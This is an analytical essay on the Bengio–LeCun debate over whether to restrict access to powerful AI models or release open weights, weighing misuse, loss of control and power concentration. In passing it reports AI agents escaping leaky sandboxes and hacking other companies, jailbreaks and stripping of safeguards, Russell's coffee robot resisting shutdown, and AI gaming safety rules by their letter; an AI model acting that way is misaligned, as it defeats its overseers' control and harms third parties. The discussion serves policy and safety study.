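# LeCun's objection that Bengio's limits on access to powerful AI would concentrate power

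## What Bengio proposed in 2023

The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton for their work on deep learning, the method of training large neural networks that underlies current AI. In 2023 Bengio and LeCun disagreed publicly over who should have access to the most powerful AI systems. Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal and the founder of the research institute Mila, wanted to limit access. LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, which let outsiders download its language models, objected that such limits would give a few companies and governments control of AI.

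The disagreement stems from a choice every developer makes after training a model, which is whether to publish its weights, the very large set of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A developer that keeps the weights on its own machines can offer the model as a service, through a website or a programming interface, and can watch for dangerous requests and cut off a customer. If the developer publishes the weights, the model is "open-weight", and anyone with suitable hardware can download it, run it in private and retrain it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that a developer cannot recall weights after releasing them, and that users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model more easily than from a closed one. Open weights also help research and innovation. Bengio and LeCun mostly say "open source", a looser phrase that can cover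 shared code, shared weights or both. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that releasing the weights of some models might enable acute misuse, and that withholding the weights of others might concentrate a great deal of power.

In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, an essay dated 22 May, Bengio (2023) argued that a publicly available recipe for dangerous AI could lead to catastrophe, but he did not propose a scheme for limiting access. He set out explicit limits a month later in the *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* on his website, and presented them to the US Senate in July.

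### The argument of the essay

The essay defines a "potentially rogue AI" as an autonomous AI system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humans. Bengio uses two hypotheses to argue that people could build one. The first is that human-level intelligence is possible in a machine because the brain is a biological machine. Anyone who rejects this must either posit a supernatural ingredient in human thought or explain why intelligence should depend on the material that carries out the computation. The second is that a computer that could learn as well as a human would generally surpass humans, because copies of a program can pool their experience over fast connections and a computer can read the whole internet, which no person can. Bengio grants that evolution gave brains some learning tricks that AI still lacks.

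Three claims follow:

1. People could build a superintelligent AI that sets and pursues its own goals, since they already know how to train weaker systems to pursue goals.
2. Such an AI would be potentially rogue unless its goals strictly included the well-being of humanity and the biosphere. Bengio imagines an AI with instructions to fix climate change that designs a virus to decimate the population, because the instructions did not make clear enough what harm meant.
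3. People could therefore build a potentially rogue AI as soon as they knew the principles behind superintelligence.

Bengio concedes to an imagined critic that these are all claims about what could happen. The rest of the essay deals with how somebody might bring about a rogue AI, where the availability of powerful AI becomes relevant.

The fastest route to a rogue AI is for someone who wants mass killing to build one. Such people are rare, and individuals generally lack the means to kill on that scale. A public recipe for a rogue AI would give them the means, especially if many people could get the code and the hardware. It would then take only "one or a few genocidal humans". Bengio contrasts this with a nuclear bomb, which requires huge capital and expertise and destroys one city or region. He also had some evidence from 2023 that safeguards would not stop such a person. Within months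 of ChatGPT's release, users had found ways to "jailbreak" it, or talk it out of its restrictions. If hardware kept getting cheaper and open-source developers kept their leading role, he thought, any hacker would probably be able to add their own instructions to a freely available model. He added that no model was yet capable enough to be used for genocide.

The other routes don't require malice. An armed force might give an AI agent the task of destroying an enemy's computer systems, and the agent might come to treat the enemy's people as obstacles. Companies fighting for market share might give their systems more autonomy because autonomous systems perform better. In both cases the harm comes from a subgoal, a step the AI adopts on the way to the goal its makers set. Bengio compares this to corporations. Society wants them to provide useful goods but tells them to maximise profit within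 the law, so they look for loopholes and lobby to change the laws in their favour. A related worry about access rules is that the firms they cover would shape them. The last route is competitive selection. Thousands or millions of researchers, engineers and hackers make small changes to AI systems, and people copy the versions that work best. This favours autonomy and skill at deception even if nobody wants either.

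Wider access to powerful AI most directly raises the risk from someone who wants to commit mass murder, because each additional person who knows how to build a dangerous system is another who might do so. It also speeds up competitive selection, because more people are tinkering with the systems. But harmful subgoals in a military or corporate system would arise inside organisations that would probably keep their access under any restriction. The essay therefore supports limiting access more strongly as a remedy for misuse than for loss of control, though Bengio worries about both.

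### What the essay recommends

The essay's main concrete proposal would limit what AI systems may do, whoever owns them. Bengio writes that a ban on powerful AI systems "beyond the abilities of GPT-4" (OpenAI's leading model at the time) that have autonomy and agency "would be a good start". This would require national regulation and treaties. He thinks rivals such as the United States, China and Russia could agree to a ban because a rogue AI would endanger everybody, just as shared danger probably led Washington and Moscow to negotiate over nuclear arms. He also wants to slow research and deployment in high-risk directions while work on medicine or climate continues.

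Bengio's remaining recommendations aim to reduce the number of people who might want to use a rogue AI to kill. He calls for less poverty and inequality, better education, worldwide mental health care and an end to war.

The GPT-4 ban would still let a developer publish the weights of a powerful model that only answered questions. In the FAQ, Bengio is confident that researchers could build a safe superhuman "oracle" with no goals of its own, but he warns that somebody could write a simple program that prompts it, step by step, for how to achieve a goal and then acts on the answers. The program Auto-GPT had already done this with ChatGPT. A method for building safe AI is therefore not enough while other people are free to depart from it, and access limits could fill this gap in the essay's ban.

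Bengio notes in the essay that some people see the danger of rogue AI as a reason to consider a global dictatorship that constantly watches every citizen, but he rejects the idea. In the version now on his website, he doubts that it would even work, because a government that controlled both a centralised AI and political power would probably focus on keeping that power, as authoritarian governments have done before, at the expense of human rights and of preventing catastrophes. He added this reason after the essay first appeared; in May he had objected only that a dictatorship would destroy democracy and human rights.

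### The limits Bengio put forward in June and July

In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio recalls that it had never occurred to him that some code should not be available to everyone. He wrote the FAQ as a dialogue with a sceptic, and the access limits appear in three of the answers.

In answer 7 the sceptic objects that limits would reduce freedom and weaken the defence against a rogue AI, because fewer people would have good AIs to fight it with. Bengio replies that not everyone should develop or use superhuman AI, just as not everyone may handle nuclear material or fly a plane. But he would restrict only superhuman systems that are "not demonstrably safe"; safe ones can help with defence. He worries most about a sudden algorithmic advance that puts one system far ahead of all others. Whoever ran it would hold "something like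 dynamite", and he would want those people to have high ethical standards and rigorous training, with a committee making the important decisions.

In answer 19, on democracy, Bengio argues that everyone should share in the profits from AI and that a large and diverse group should help decide which systems to build, but that this does not mean everyone should be allowed to own one. He repeats Hinton's question of how people would feel about the open-source development of nuclear weapons.

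In answer 20, the most specific, Bengio says that "we should consider limiting access" to large general-purpose systems that people could turn into weapons. Developers would not share the code or weights of such systems, and would hold back some of the engineering tricks that make them work. Ideally the systems would belong to neutral international organisations, which he pictures as a combination of the International Atomic Energy Agency and CERN, the European physics laboratory. He admits that less sharing would slow beneficial research too, but he expects that a secret project to build a rogue AI would have less money and fewer leading scientists.

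The descriptions of what to restrict in answers 7 and 20 do not quite match. A model could be demonstrably safe in the sense that it never escapes its operators' control, yet still be useful to a terrorist. Answer 7 might allow everyone access to such a model, while answer 20 might not. Whether the two answers conflict depends largely on whether "safe" includes safety against deliberate misuse once the weights are public, which the FAQ does not specify.

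By July the proposal looked more like a law. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) listed access first among four factors that governments can influence; the others were misalignment, the raw intellectual power of a system, and the scope of its actions. He compared access to powerful AI with permission to fly passenger jets or a national security clearance, which go only to people who have shown they are skilled and trustworthy. For systems above a "critical threshold of competency", only licensed individuals and organisations would have access to the source code and the trained model. In the same recommendation, he proposed that a substantial fraction of licence holders be required to spread the benefits, through public funding, public-good objectives or both, so that power would not concentrate in a few licensed corporations.

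At the hearing, Bengio went further. According to the transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), he warned that anyone could take a model that had cost about a hundred million dollars to train and cheaply adapt it for trolling or deepfakes. When the chairman asked for fixes, he said an immediate one was "to avoid releasing more of these pretrained large models". That included the kind of models companies were already publishing in 2023, which were far from superhuman. He also described himself as a lifelong advocate of open source and said that only a tiny minority of open-source code could be dangerous. Still, the FAQ alone suggests that his proposal concerned hypothetical future systems, whereas his testimony gave companies that published their weights reason to think it applied to their next release.

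### How much would fewer users reduce the risk?

Bengio attached a number to access limits in the FAQ. Bengio asks readers to estimate the probability of four statements, all on the assumption that society makes no relevant change to its regulations:

- **A:** within 10 years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
- **B:** if A is true, someone on Earth will intentionally instruct such an AI to do something catastrophic.
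- **C:** if A is true, someone on Earth will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- **D:** if A is true and B or C happens, existing defences will prevent a catastrophe.

The risk is then approximately

PA × (1 − (1 − PB) × (1 − PC)) × (1 − PD).

The middle term is the chance that B or C or both happen, assuming the two are independent. With made-up values of 50% for A, 30% for B, 40% for C and 60% for D, the middle term is 58% and the whole product is 0.5 × 0.58 × 0.4, or about 12%.

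Bengio adds in parentheses that if 1,000 times fewer people had access, the total risk would fall by nearly the same factor. He does not derive this, but his reasoning presumably rests on B and C. Both concern whether *someone on Earth* will do a certain thing, so both depend on how many people could do it.

A simple model, which is not Bengio's, shows when he is right. Suppose N people have access, and each independently has a chance p of setting off a catastrophe, whether on purpose or by mistake. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which takes the place of the middle term. Cutting access 1,000-fold, from a million people to a thousand, then has these effects:

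| Chance p per person | Risk with 1,000,000 people | Risk with 1,000 people | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.1% | 0.0001% | about 1,000-fold |
| 1 in 1 million | 63% | 0.1% | about 630-fold |
| 1 in 100,000 | near 100% | 1% | about 100-fold |
| 1 in 10,000 | near 100% | 9.5% | about 10-fold |

The remark holds if dangerous users are very rare, but it is far off if they are more common. If one user in 10,000 were dangerous, a million users would include about 100 people who would set off a catastrophe. One is enough, so most of the cut only removes surplus culprits. The cut is still well worth making in that case, because it removes about 90 percentage points of risk, compared with a tenth of a point in the top row. Bengio gave the Senate a lower figure in July, saying that the right regulation as a whole might make a rogue AI less likely "by maybe a factor of 100", according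 to the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript.

The model also gives each of the thousand people who keep access the same chance of causing a catastrophe as anyone else in the million. Bengio would say their chance is lower, since licences are meant to select careful people. If so, the table understates the benefit. But the thousand would presumably include the staff of the leading companies and of armed forces, the organisations whose competition he fears. If each of the thousand had a one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, while everyone else's stayed at one in a million, the cut would lower the risk only from about 86% to 63%.

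The calculation also assumes that D, the chance that defences hold, stays the same. The sceptic in question 7 thinks restrictions would weaken those defences. If PD fell from 90% to 80%, the last term of the formula would double. That would matter little against a 630-fold reduction but would cancel much of a tenfold one. Bengio's exemption for demonstrably safe systems is meant to prevent this weakening, but it works only if somebody can demonstrate that a system is safe.

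Bengio's formula has no separate term for power concentration, although he warns in answer 22 against policies that would "magnify an already unfair concentration of power". B could include it, because he counts severe damage to democracy and human rights among the catastrophes he wants to prevent. A licence holder who used a superhuman AI to seize power would then count toward B. The chance per person of that kind of catastrophe may well be higher among the few who hold the technology than among the public, and LeCun's objection is based on much the same suspicion.

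## LeCun's case for open models

LeCun does not appear to have replied directly to Bengio's May essay. He made his objection over the following months in a public debate, on Facebook and X, and in interviews, often while answering someone else. He was still making it in November 2026.

### The exchanges of 2023

In the Munk Debate of 22 June, Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark defended the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat, and LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell opposed it. Karl von Wendt, who sided with Bengio, reports in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023) that LeCun accepted that superintelligent AI was possible but thought it no more likely than an asteroid to wipe out humanity, because people would not build unsafe AI and the "good guys" would have better AI than malicious users. In this account, LeCun also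 wanted AI development to be open source. Support for the motion fell from 67% of the audience to 64%, and Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) lists the result as a win for LeCun's side. Such a small shift means little, though, because the voting system apparently broke down at the end and the organisers had to collect the second vote by email.

The two men argued about access to powerful AI in October, in a Facebook thread that VentureBeat reported. LeCun had urged AI scientists who trusted the technology, whom he called the "silent majority," to speak up. Bengio replied that nobody yet knew how to design safe, powerful AI, and he compared open-sourcing such systems to freely handing out dangerous weapons. LeCun rejected the comparison, saying that people design AI to enhance human intelligence, not to cause harm. He added that a lot of money was already going into safety,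 and that researchers should design systems to be safe instead of imagining catastrophes. Jason Eisner, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University and Microsoft, defended the weapons analogy. Bengio agreed with Eisner and said that although nobody could reduce the risk to zero, restricting access to powerful systems would limit the harm.

LeCun's answer about weapons addresses what AI is for, but Bengio was worried about what somebody could do with it. A technology can have a peaceful purpose and still be restricted, as with passenger jets, which not everyone is allowed to fly.

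The argument moved to X at the end of October, just before the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park. LeCun had recently told the *Financial Times* that regulating AI research would lead to regulatory capture, in which the leading firms would shape the rules to their own advantage. According to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*, he blamed a "superiority complex" among companies that thought only they could be trusted with AI.

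LeCun's main post on X, around 29 October, was a reply to Tegmark, though The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* describes its targets as Hinton, Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Futurism quoted LeCun as writing that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were "the ones doing massive corporate lobbying". He added that if the "fear-mongering campaigns" succeeded, a small number of companies would control AI. In a separate post to Hinton, quoted in Business Insider's *The 'stakes are too high' to ignore extinction risks of AI* (2023), he wrote that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" people who wanted to protect their business by banning open research and open models.

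### Five claims and how they fit together

LeCun's posts and interviews contain five separate claims:

1. The leading AI companies lobby for safety rules that would protect them from competition.
2. Bengio and Hinton help these companies without meaning to, because their warnings give the lobbyists ammunition.
3. If governments restrict open release, a few companies in the United States and China will control AI.
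4. This would be a disaster for democracy and culture, because AI will mediate most of what people read and know.
5. The extinction scenarios are implausible, and engineers can build AI that is safe and controllable.

Restrictions could concentrate power even if no company had lobbied for them. Licences and safety tests cost money, and honest officials might write a rule that only the richest firms could afford to follow. Companies might also lobby hard and fail. The charge that Bengio was helping the lobbyists has no bearing on whether he was right, since a true warning can also be useful to a lobbyist.

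The first four claims show at most that restrictions have serious drawbacks. LeCun's conclusion that governments should not impose them also requires the danger from open release to be small. In a collection of posts on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, LeCun describes Tegmark as claiming that existential risk is "disconnected from the question of open source AI". That separation is reasonable when asking whether superhuman AI would be dangerous, but the decision whether to release it depends on both the danger and the drawbacks of restrictions.

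A rough calculation, which is not LeCun's, shows how much work the fifth claim does. Suppose restrictions lower the probability of extinction by r and raise the probability of lasting control by a few companies by c. If extinction would be k times as bad as such control, the restrictions are worth having when k × r is greater than c. With k set at 10, an arbitrary figure that many people would find far too low, the break-even points are:

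| Extinction risk that restrictions remove | Added risk of lasting corporate control that would cancel the benefit |
|---|---|
| 12 percentage points (all the risk in Bengio's made-up FAQ example) | 120 points, which is impossible |
| 1 percentage point | 10 points |
| 1 in 100 million (Tegmark's figure for an asteroid, according to von Wendt) | 1 in 10 million |

If LeCun is right about the asteroid, almost any concern about corporate power is enough to reject the restrictions, but if Bengio's example is closer to the truth, no amount of concern is enough. Evidence about concentration of power matters most between these extremes, when someone thinks restrictions might reduce the risk by about a percentage point. The calculation leaves out harm short of extinction, such as a large cyberattack, which would count in favour of restrictions. It also leaves out any chance that restrictions would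 weaken the world's defences, which would count against them.

### Who wants restrictions?

LeCun soon softened the charge against the companies. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, had told the *Australian Financial Review* that big technology firms were "lying" about some AI risks to bring on strict regulation and shut out competitors. Ng also wrote that his greatest fear was that lobbyists would use overhyped risks to pass rules that suppressed open source. LeCun replied that "lying" was a big word he had not used. VentureBeat reported that he thought some of the leaders were "genuinely worried" but wrong, and that theyَ believed it was fine for them, but not the populace, to build powerful AI.

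This makes the charge more plausible, because sincere people can also ask for rules that happen to suit them. It also makes the charge less damning, because the companies may believe what they say.

Hassabis told CNBC that he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments. He said that misuse by bad actors and the difficulty of controlling more capable systems were real risks that needed early attention. Hassabis was one of the people LeCun accused, so his denial is weak evidence against the charge. Hinton is a better counterexample, because he had left Google that May to speak freely about the dangers of AI.

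Better evidence came in July 2026, after a Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3, nearly matched the performance of the leading American systems. Dozens of companies, including Google, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter asking the US government not to restrict open-weight models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Two of the three companies LeCun had accused in 2023 therefore now publicly opposed such restrictions. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the only leading lab that declined to sign. Signing a letter takes little effort, and a company may ask for something else in private, but the letter is hard to reconcile with the idea that the leading labs as a group want to outlaw their open competitors.

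Companies on the open side have interests too. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on. Meta may have hoped that its Llama models would become a standard platform for AI applications, as Google's Android did for phones, and that it could then sell services on top. The Decoder suggested this motive in 2023, but thought that LeCun was expressing his own beliefs, since he could have worked anywhere.

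LeCun has kept making the same case for open models since leaving Meta, which supports that reading. Fortune (2025) reported in November that he was in early talks to fund a startup on "world models", AI that learns how the physical world works from video and spatial data. He now chairs that startup, AMI Labs. Meta also still makes the case for open models. Chan and Ortutay (2026) noted that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk, days after one of the company's models had hacked another company.

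### What control by a few companies would mean

LeCun gave his fullest account of the danger of concentrating control over AI in a June 2026 keynote at the United Nations' Open Source Week, transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026). He said that people already ask AI assistants questions instead of going to a library or a primary source, and that they will soon do so all day through devices such as smart glasses. He argued that no AI system is unbiased, so if a handful of American and Chinese companies supply all the assistants, their biases will shape everyone's information and harm minority languages, political debate and human rights. He wants many different assistants for the same reason that a democracy needs many newspapers. Open models would make this affordable, he argued, because a country or a charity could adapt one without paying to train its own from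 scratch. *For Most of the World, Open-Source AI Is the Only Way Forward* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that delegates from Morocco, Sierra Leone and Jamaica agreed with him.

This is the most convincing part of LeCun's case, and accepting it requires no view about extinction. But it is less clear that Bengio's proposal would lead to the future LeCun describes. In 2023 LeCun warned about governments regulating open-source AI "out of existence". In his FAQ, Bengio proposed restricting only very powerful systems, although his advice to the Senate to stop releasing large pretrained models went a good deal further. Still, a country could have an assistant in its own language without a model that can help design a virus.

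LeCun could reply to this with what he told the UN, that "people will just use the best system that's around". If so, an open model that must stay well behind the best closed ones will not find many users, and the variety he wants will not appear. The size of gap that matters probably depends on the task. Most people may not notice a small gap when they ask about the news, but a company choosing a programming tool might.

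A second difficulty is that open release may not spread power very far. Training a leading model costs billions of dollars, so only a few organisations can make one to release. They decide what goes into it and can keep the next one closed. Chinese developers already dominate the open-weight category, as Axios noted. Users can keep a model they have downloaded, which protects them if a company changes its prices or politics, but they still depend on somebody else for a better one.

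LeCun's remedy is Project Tapestry, which he started with colleagues at the AI Alliance, a non-profit that promotes open-source AI. Each participant would train a shared model on its own data and computers and send the others only the resulting parameters, so the data would never leave its owner. The project held its first workshop in Paris in May 2026, with participants from countries including India, Japan, Kazakhstan and Vietnam. LeCun expects open platforms to win as they did on the internet, where free software on cheap machines replaced the expensive servers of firms such as Sun Microsystems. The comparison only partly holds, because volunteers could write that software on ordinary computers, while training a powerful AI model takes far more computing power.

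Other advocates of open models say more about economics and research. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told a committee of the US House of Representatives in June 2023 that open-source AI spreads the economic gains by letting many small companies build on it. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, worries about who gets to do research in his July 2026 essay *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. He gives the example of a policy under which Anthropic could silently worsen a model's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism. Konwinski writes that "good intentions are not a governance system" and objects that the company assumed the decision was its to make.

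Konwinski disagrees with LeCun about the danger. He thinks AI could well enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, and he does not want "openness at all costs". He proposes a research commons, funded by public and philanthropic money, where scientists from many institutions could work on leading models. More researchers could then find mistakes, which he considers essential to safety. Someone who shares LeCun's fear of concentration but not his confidence about safety might reach a similar position. The commons is closer to the neutral international organisations in Bengio's FAQ than to publishing every model's weights.

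### Are safe designs enough?

LeCun told the *Financial Times* there was "no question" that machines would surpass humans in most areas, and Bengio told Business Insider that the two agreed this could take from a few years to a few decades. LeCun is nonetheless confident that AI will be safe. He argues that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and that the systems of 2023 lacked real reasoning, planning and understanding of the world. He believes engineers can control future systems by building in objectives and guardrails. He also thinks calls to regulate research, as opposed to products, imply that AI developers are incompetent, reckless or evil. Bengio replied that "nobody knows" whether AI will be safe, including LeCun.

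The point about dominance does not address the argument in Bengio's essay that an AI could harm people as a step towards a goal somebody gave it. A safe design would also not be enough unless everyone with a powerful model used it or defenders could stop those who did not. Anyone with the weights can try to remove the guardrails, so LeCun's case for open release depends heavily on his claim in the Munk Debate that the good guys will have better AI. That claim may hold for some threats but not others.

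LeCun restated his view in October 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents had acted outside their developers' control, including a July hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He had "zero concerns" about the incidents, Forlini reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026). He said the agents had done what people asked them to, but the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". He added that many AI labs do not understand cybersecurity.

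LeCun may be right about the cause, but his explanation is hard to reconcile with his earlier confidence that people would not build unsafe AI. If a company with OpenAI's resources can fail so badly at containment, some of the people who download a powerful open model will surely do worse. He could fairly respond that such a company should not have sole control of the technology either.

### The quarrel with Anthropic

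By 2026 LeCun was directing the argument mainly at Amodei. In November 2025, after Anthropic described a cyberattack carried out largely by AI, he had accused the company of using questionable studies to frighten legislators into rules that would hurt open models. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, also accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, according to The Decoder.

In his UN keynote, LeCun compared limiting access to AI on security grounds to limiting the printing press in the fifteenth century, and called it "medieval obscurantism". He repeated the comparison that month at the VivaTech fair in Paris, this time about a US government order that barred foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models. "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no," he said, according to TechCentral.ie. The comparison suits an AI that answers questions about history much better than it suits an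 agent that can break into a computer network, because a book cannot carry out the instructions printed in it.

The American order does not fit well with the theory that Anthropic stokes fear for profit. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) reported a *Financial Times* count of official statements, posts and articles, in which five of every 1,000 words from Anthropic and Amodei concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, against 0.6 for OpenAI and Altman. Critics said this talk had helped bring about the order. If the warnings were a plan to capture regulators, their first result was that some of Anthropic's own customers lost access. But the episode supports LeCun's broader worry, since one government was able to decide which nationalities could use a leading model.

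On 22 November LeCun wrote on X that Amodei's "spiel since GPT-2 has always been about hyping the dangers" to make open models illegal and stay in control. Faisal (2026), in *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*, reported that LeCun was responding to a video in which Amodei told Congress that a developer loses all control over a model once it releases the weights. The video came from a Senate hearing at which Bengio also testified. *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site 观察者网, dates the hearing to July 2023.

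GPT-2 is a language model whose full version OpenAI held back in 2019, when Amodei was its vice president of research, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news. Researchers at Cornell University later rated the credibility of its output on a ten-point scale. The full model scored 6.91 and a smaller version that OpenAI had already released scored 6.72, so holding back the full model probably achieved little. This supports LeCun's view of the 2019 decision, but it doesn't show how dangerous much stronger models are.

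LeCun's view of Amodei's motive is less clear. In October he had called Amodei "deluded" and described warnings that AI could kill everyone as "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Calling Amodei deluded implies that he believes his own warnings, and someone using them as a ploy would presumably choose more effective marketing. The 2023 concession that some leaders were sincere fits the October interview better than the November post.

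Amodei had not publicly answered the post by 25 November, but he had addressed the accusation in a statement on 27 July. He wrote that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that open models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He argued that banning American firms from using Chinese open models would shield American AI companies from competition without stopping terrorists. He asked instead for tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He doubted that wide access would favour defenders, because in biology an attacker with a capable model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years.

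The software blogger Xe Iaso, in *Anthropic posted cringe on main* (2026), replied that these demands amount to a ban on open-weight models, whatever Amodei calls them. Whether the tests would have that effect depends on their details. Amodei himself says it is very difficult to apply guardrails to open models or monitor their use. Suppose the testers check whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon after a user has stripped out its safeguards. A developer that keeps the weights private might pass by showing that it can prevent this, but the same model would fail if its weights were published. Developers would then be unable to release the weights of the most capable models. Weaker models would remain free to download, and LeCun's fear would come true only if regulators set the threshold low enough to catch the models that most people and countries need.

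## Bengio's reply on misuse, loss of control and shared governance

Bengio agrees with LeCun that limits on access could concentrate power, and he raised the problem before LeCun's posts on X. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, published in September 2023, Bengio warned that licences and restrictions on open-source distribution could harm democracy, because whoever controlled the few permitted laboratories might hold "dangerously excessive power". Two months later he told Business Insider that existential risk was one problem and concentration of power "the number two problem". He also advised governments not to listen only to technology companies when writing the rules.

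Bengio has since changed his ranking of these risks. In April 2026 he told Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, that he was worried about a small group using AI to build a worldwide dictatorship. According to Wiblin's highlights of the interview, he thought this was probably more likely than loss of control. His reason was that he now saw a way to avoid unintended loss of control, so he may have lowered his estimate of that risk without raising his estimate of dictatorship. He still thinks open weights are the wrong remedy for concentrated power.

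### Why Bengio would withhold the most capable weights

Bengio gave his fullest answer to open-source advocates in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024). He accepted that open release might at that time have done safety more good than harm, since it let academics study the models, which did not yet seem powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (2025), he added that his own group builds on open models and that open weights share power "in a way". He objects, however, to releasing models that approach or exceed human ability.

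Bengio asks whether it would be best to publish the DNA sequence of an extremely dangerous virus. Anyone who finds the answer obvious, he writes, should think twice about publishing the algorithms and parameters of an AI that matches human experts at nearly every mental task. He concludes that sharing knowledge is not always good, which he calls a painful conclusion. But the sequence of a deadly virus has few uses outside research, while a general-purpose AI has many harmless ones, so withholding the AI would give up more benefits.

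Someone therefore has to decide which models are too dangerous to publish. Bengio asks whether company CEOs or democratically chosen governments should decide, and thinks the answer is obvious to anyone who believes in democracy. This is a good reply to the idea that open release is the democratic option. Meta decided to publish the weights of its Llama models, and the people who would bear any risk had no vote. National governments cannot fully solve this problem either, because a model published in one country soon reaches all the others.

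A wrong decision to publish a model is also hard to correct. Bengio admits that people can jailbreak closed models too, but he says attackers find weaknesses much more easily in open ones, and the developer cannot fix the copies that people already have. Users can also train the model further on new examples (fine-tuning), which may bring out dangerous abilities that nobody noticed before release.

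Published weights would also make a treaty harder to enforce. Bengio hopes governments could verify compliance by controlling the advanced chips needed to train powerful AI, since very few companies make them. But running or fine-tuning a trained model costs little and does not require the best chips, so these controls would not stop people who already had the weights from doing either.

LeCun claimed in the Munk Debate that good people's AIs would defeat bad people's. Bengio finds two flaws in this claim. An owner's good intentions don't guarantee that the AI will behave well, and a majority of good AIs could still lose if attacking is easier than defending. A rogue AI could pick the weapon that most favours the attacker. Like Amodei, Bengio is thinking of biological weapons. The AI could develop a pathogen in secret and release it all at once. Armies rarely use such weapons because the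 disease might spread to their own side, but that risk wouldn't deter an AI trying to kill everyone.

Defenders will also have strong AI, and in some fields that may be enough. A software company can search its own code for flaws before an attacker sees it, and one patch can protect millions of computers. Defenders also have far more money and computing power than most criminals. Bengio's argument is therefore stronger for biology than for computer security, though an attacker who can choose between them will presumably pick the one with the weaker defence.

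Finally, Bengio points out that open weights would leave power with the few organisations that can afford to train the most advanced systems. One of his examples shows why LeCun worries about those organisations. Bengio cites a study from EPFL, a Swiss university, in which GPT-4 was more persuasive than ordinary people when it had personal information about its audience. He asks what would happen if somebody trained such a system on millions of conversations until it could change anyone's mind about anything. A company with a popular chatbot already has millions of conversations, so it could probably train such a system more easily than a hacker with a downloaded model.

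### Would a safe design make limits unnecessary?

LeCun discounts the danger from open release partly because he expects engineers to build safety into the design. He and Bengio argued about this in a 2019 Facebook thread, part of which the French site Parlons Futur reproduces. Bengio asked LeCun to respond to Stuart Russell's argument that a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to protect itself, even against people who want to switch it off, because it cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead. LeCun answered that the robot would lose this reason once it had delivered the coffee. He added that someone would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine open-ended objectives with no safeguards in them.

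In lecture slides from January 2024, LeCun (2024) called for AI that is safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". Such a system would plan its actions to fulfil an objective that includes safeguards. He expects people to stay in charge of even very capable systems. In *Learning Abstractions*, a 2026 conversation with the Google executive James Manyika, LeCun compared future AI to a staff of research assistants who may be better than us at solving problems, and said "we will still be their boss".

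Bengio's 2024 post explains why he thinks safeguards in the objective may fail. Suppose developers give an AI a main goal, G, and a safety rule, S, written in ordinary language. If there is an easy way to achieve G that respects every interpretation of S, the AI can safely take it. If there isn't, the AI has to search for a solution and is likely to follow the letter of S but not its spirit, like the corporations in his 2023 essay. Nobody knows how to write a complete list of what is unacceptable. Fetching coffee is an easy case because the task is short and rarely conflicts with a sensible safety rule. Running a company for ten years is harder because the task is long and conflicts with such rules more often.

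Bengio has since become more hopeful about design himself. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that is developing what he calls Scientist AI. Current language models learn to imitate people and then to please them, and he thinks they pick up hidden goals from both. Scientist AI would instead learn to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. It could then predict whether another AI's next action would cause harm and, if so, block it. Bengio told Fortune (2026) he was "very confident" that people could build AI without hidden goals.

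Both men therefore expect a safe design to be possible, though they favour different ones. Bengio still does not support open release, because his guarantee covers only what the AI does of its own accord. He told Wiblin that bad people could still use it for bad ends, and that somebody who wanted AI to replace humanity "could just remove the guardrail". LeCun's answer about the coffee robot has the same gap, because he assumes that whoever sets the objective wants the safeguards.

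### Checks on those who keep access

If only a few organisations may hold the most powerful AI, someone has to stop them from abusing it. In the 2024 post, Bengio proposes to spread control over the systems without spreading the systems themselves:

- **Boards.** Governments could require AI companies to give board seats to civil society, independent scientists and the international community. These members could object if the executives put profit or their own power ahead of the public.
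- **Public scrutiny.** Companies would have to disclose what their systems can do, though not necessarily how they built them. The public could then protest before a company misused a new ability.
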